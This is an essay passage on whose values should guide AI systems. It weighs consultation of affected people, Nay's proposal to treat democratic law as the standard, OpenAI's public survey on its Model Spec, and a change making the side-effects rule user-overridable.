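There are two arguments for consulting people like Leo. The first is that people an AI system can harm are owed some say in its goals, whether or not they are well informed. The second is that they know things others don't. Leo knows whether he minds people discussing his drinking, and a cyclist knows which kinds of overtaking are frightening. Nay writes that the developers of AI "are disconnected from those affected", wherever they develop it. Users may be just as disconnected, since they get the benefit while someone else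 may be harmed. So if only designers and operators are consulted, the people affected have no say and their knowledge goes unused.

Affected people often have incomplete knowledge, though. The women whom Amazon's recruitment tool marked down could have known that they had not got the job, but not that a phrase on their résumés was the reason, because that only shows when someone compares many applications. Affected people are well placed to report a harm, but tracing it to a fault in the goal usually takes access to the system that they don't have. Their knowledge therefore has to be combined with that of people who have this access.

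Nay argues that AI systems should take democratically made law as their source of society's values, because it is the most legitimate summary of those values available. Surveys, paid labelers' judgments about whether situations are ethical, and developers' beliefs all lack an authoritative way to combine many views into one. Law has such a procedure, and courts can settle disagreements about what the law requires.

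Nay concedes that law also reflects who has held power, and so combines people's preferences imperfectly. This matters most for the people the proposal should protect, because those with little political influence are more likely to suffer from a system's side effects and less likely to have shaped the law used to judge those effects. People in other countries had no vote on that law. Many hurtful acts are also legal. In most places, the user would break no law by announcing Leo's sobriety to all his friends. Nay can answer that people can improve bad law through politics, and that taking law as the standard would give them more reason to do so. But changing the law takes years, and the system is already operating during that time.

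Companies can also ask the public. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. It reported that they largely agreed with the document, and changed some of the passages where they didn't. OpenAI says feedback forms, published criticism and other efforts to gather democratic input have led to many more changes.

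Such a survey can reveal a rule that most people find wrong. But it gathers opinions about rules, while affected people have special knowledge of harm they have experienced. A sample of a thousand people from many countries may include hardly anyone whose secrets a model has disclosed. Broad agreement can also hide a small group for whom the rule is a disaster. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept, so the survey only informed the designer's judgement.

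The October update contains a small change that is relevant to these people. The rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects used to belong to the highest level of authority, but thezvi notes that OpenAI has moved it to the level that users can explicitly override. He regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Hard rules against serious harm still apply, but a user can now waive the precaution for lesser side effects, even when they affect someone else.
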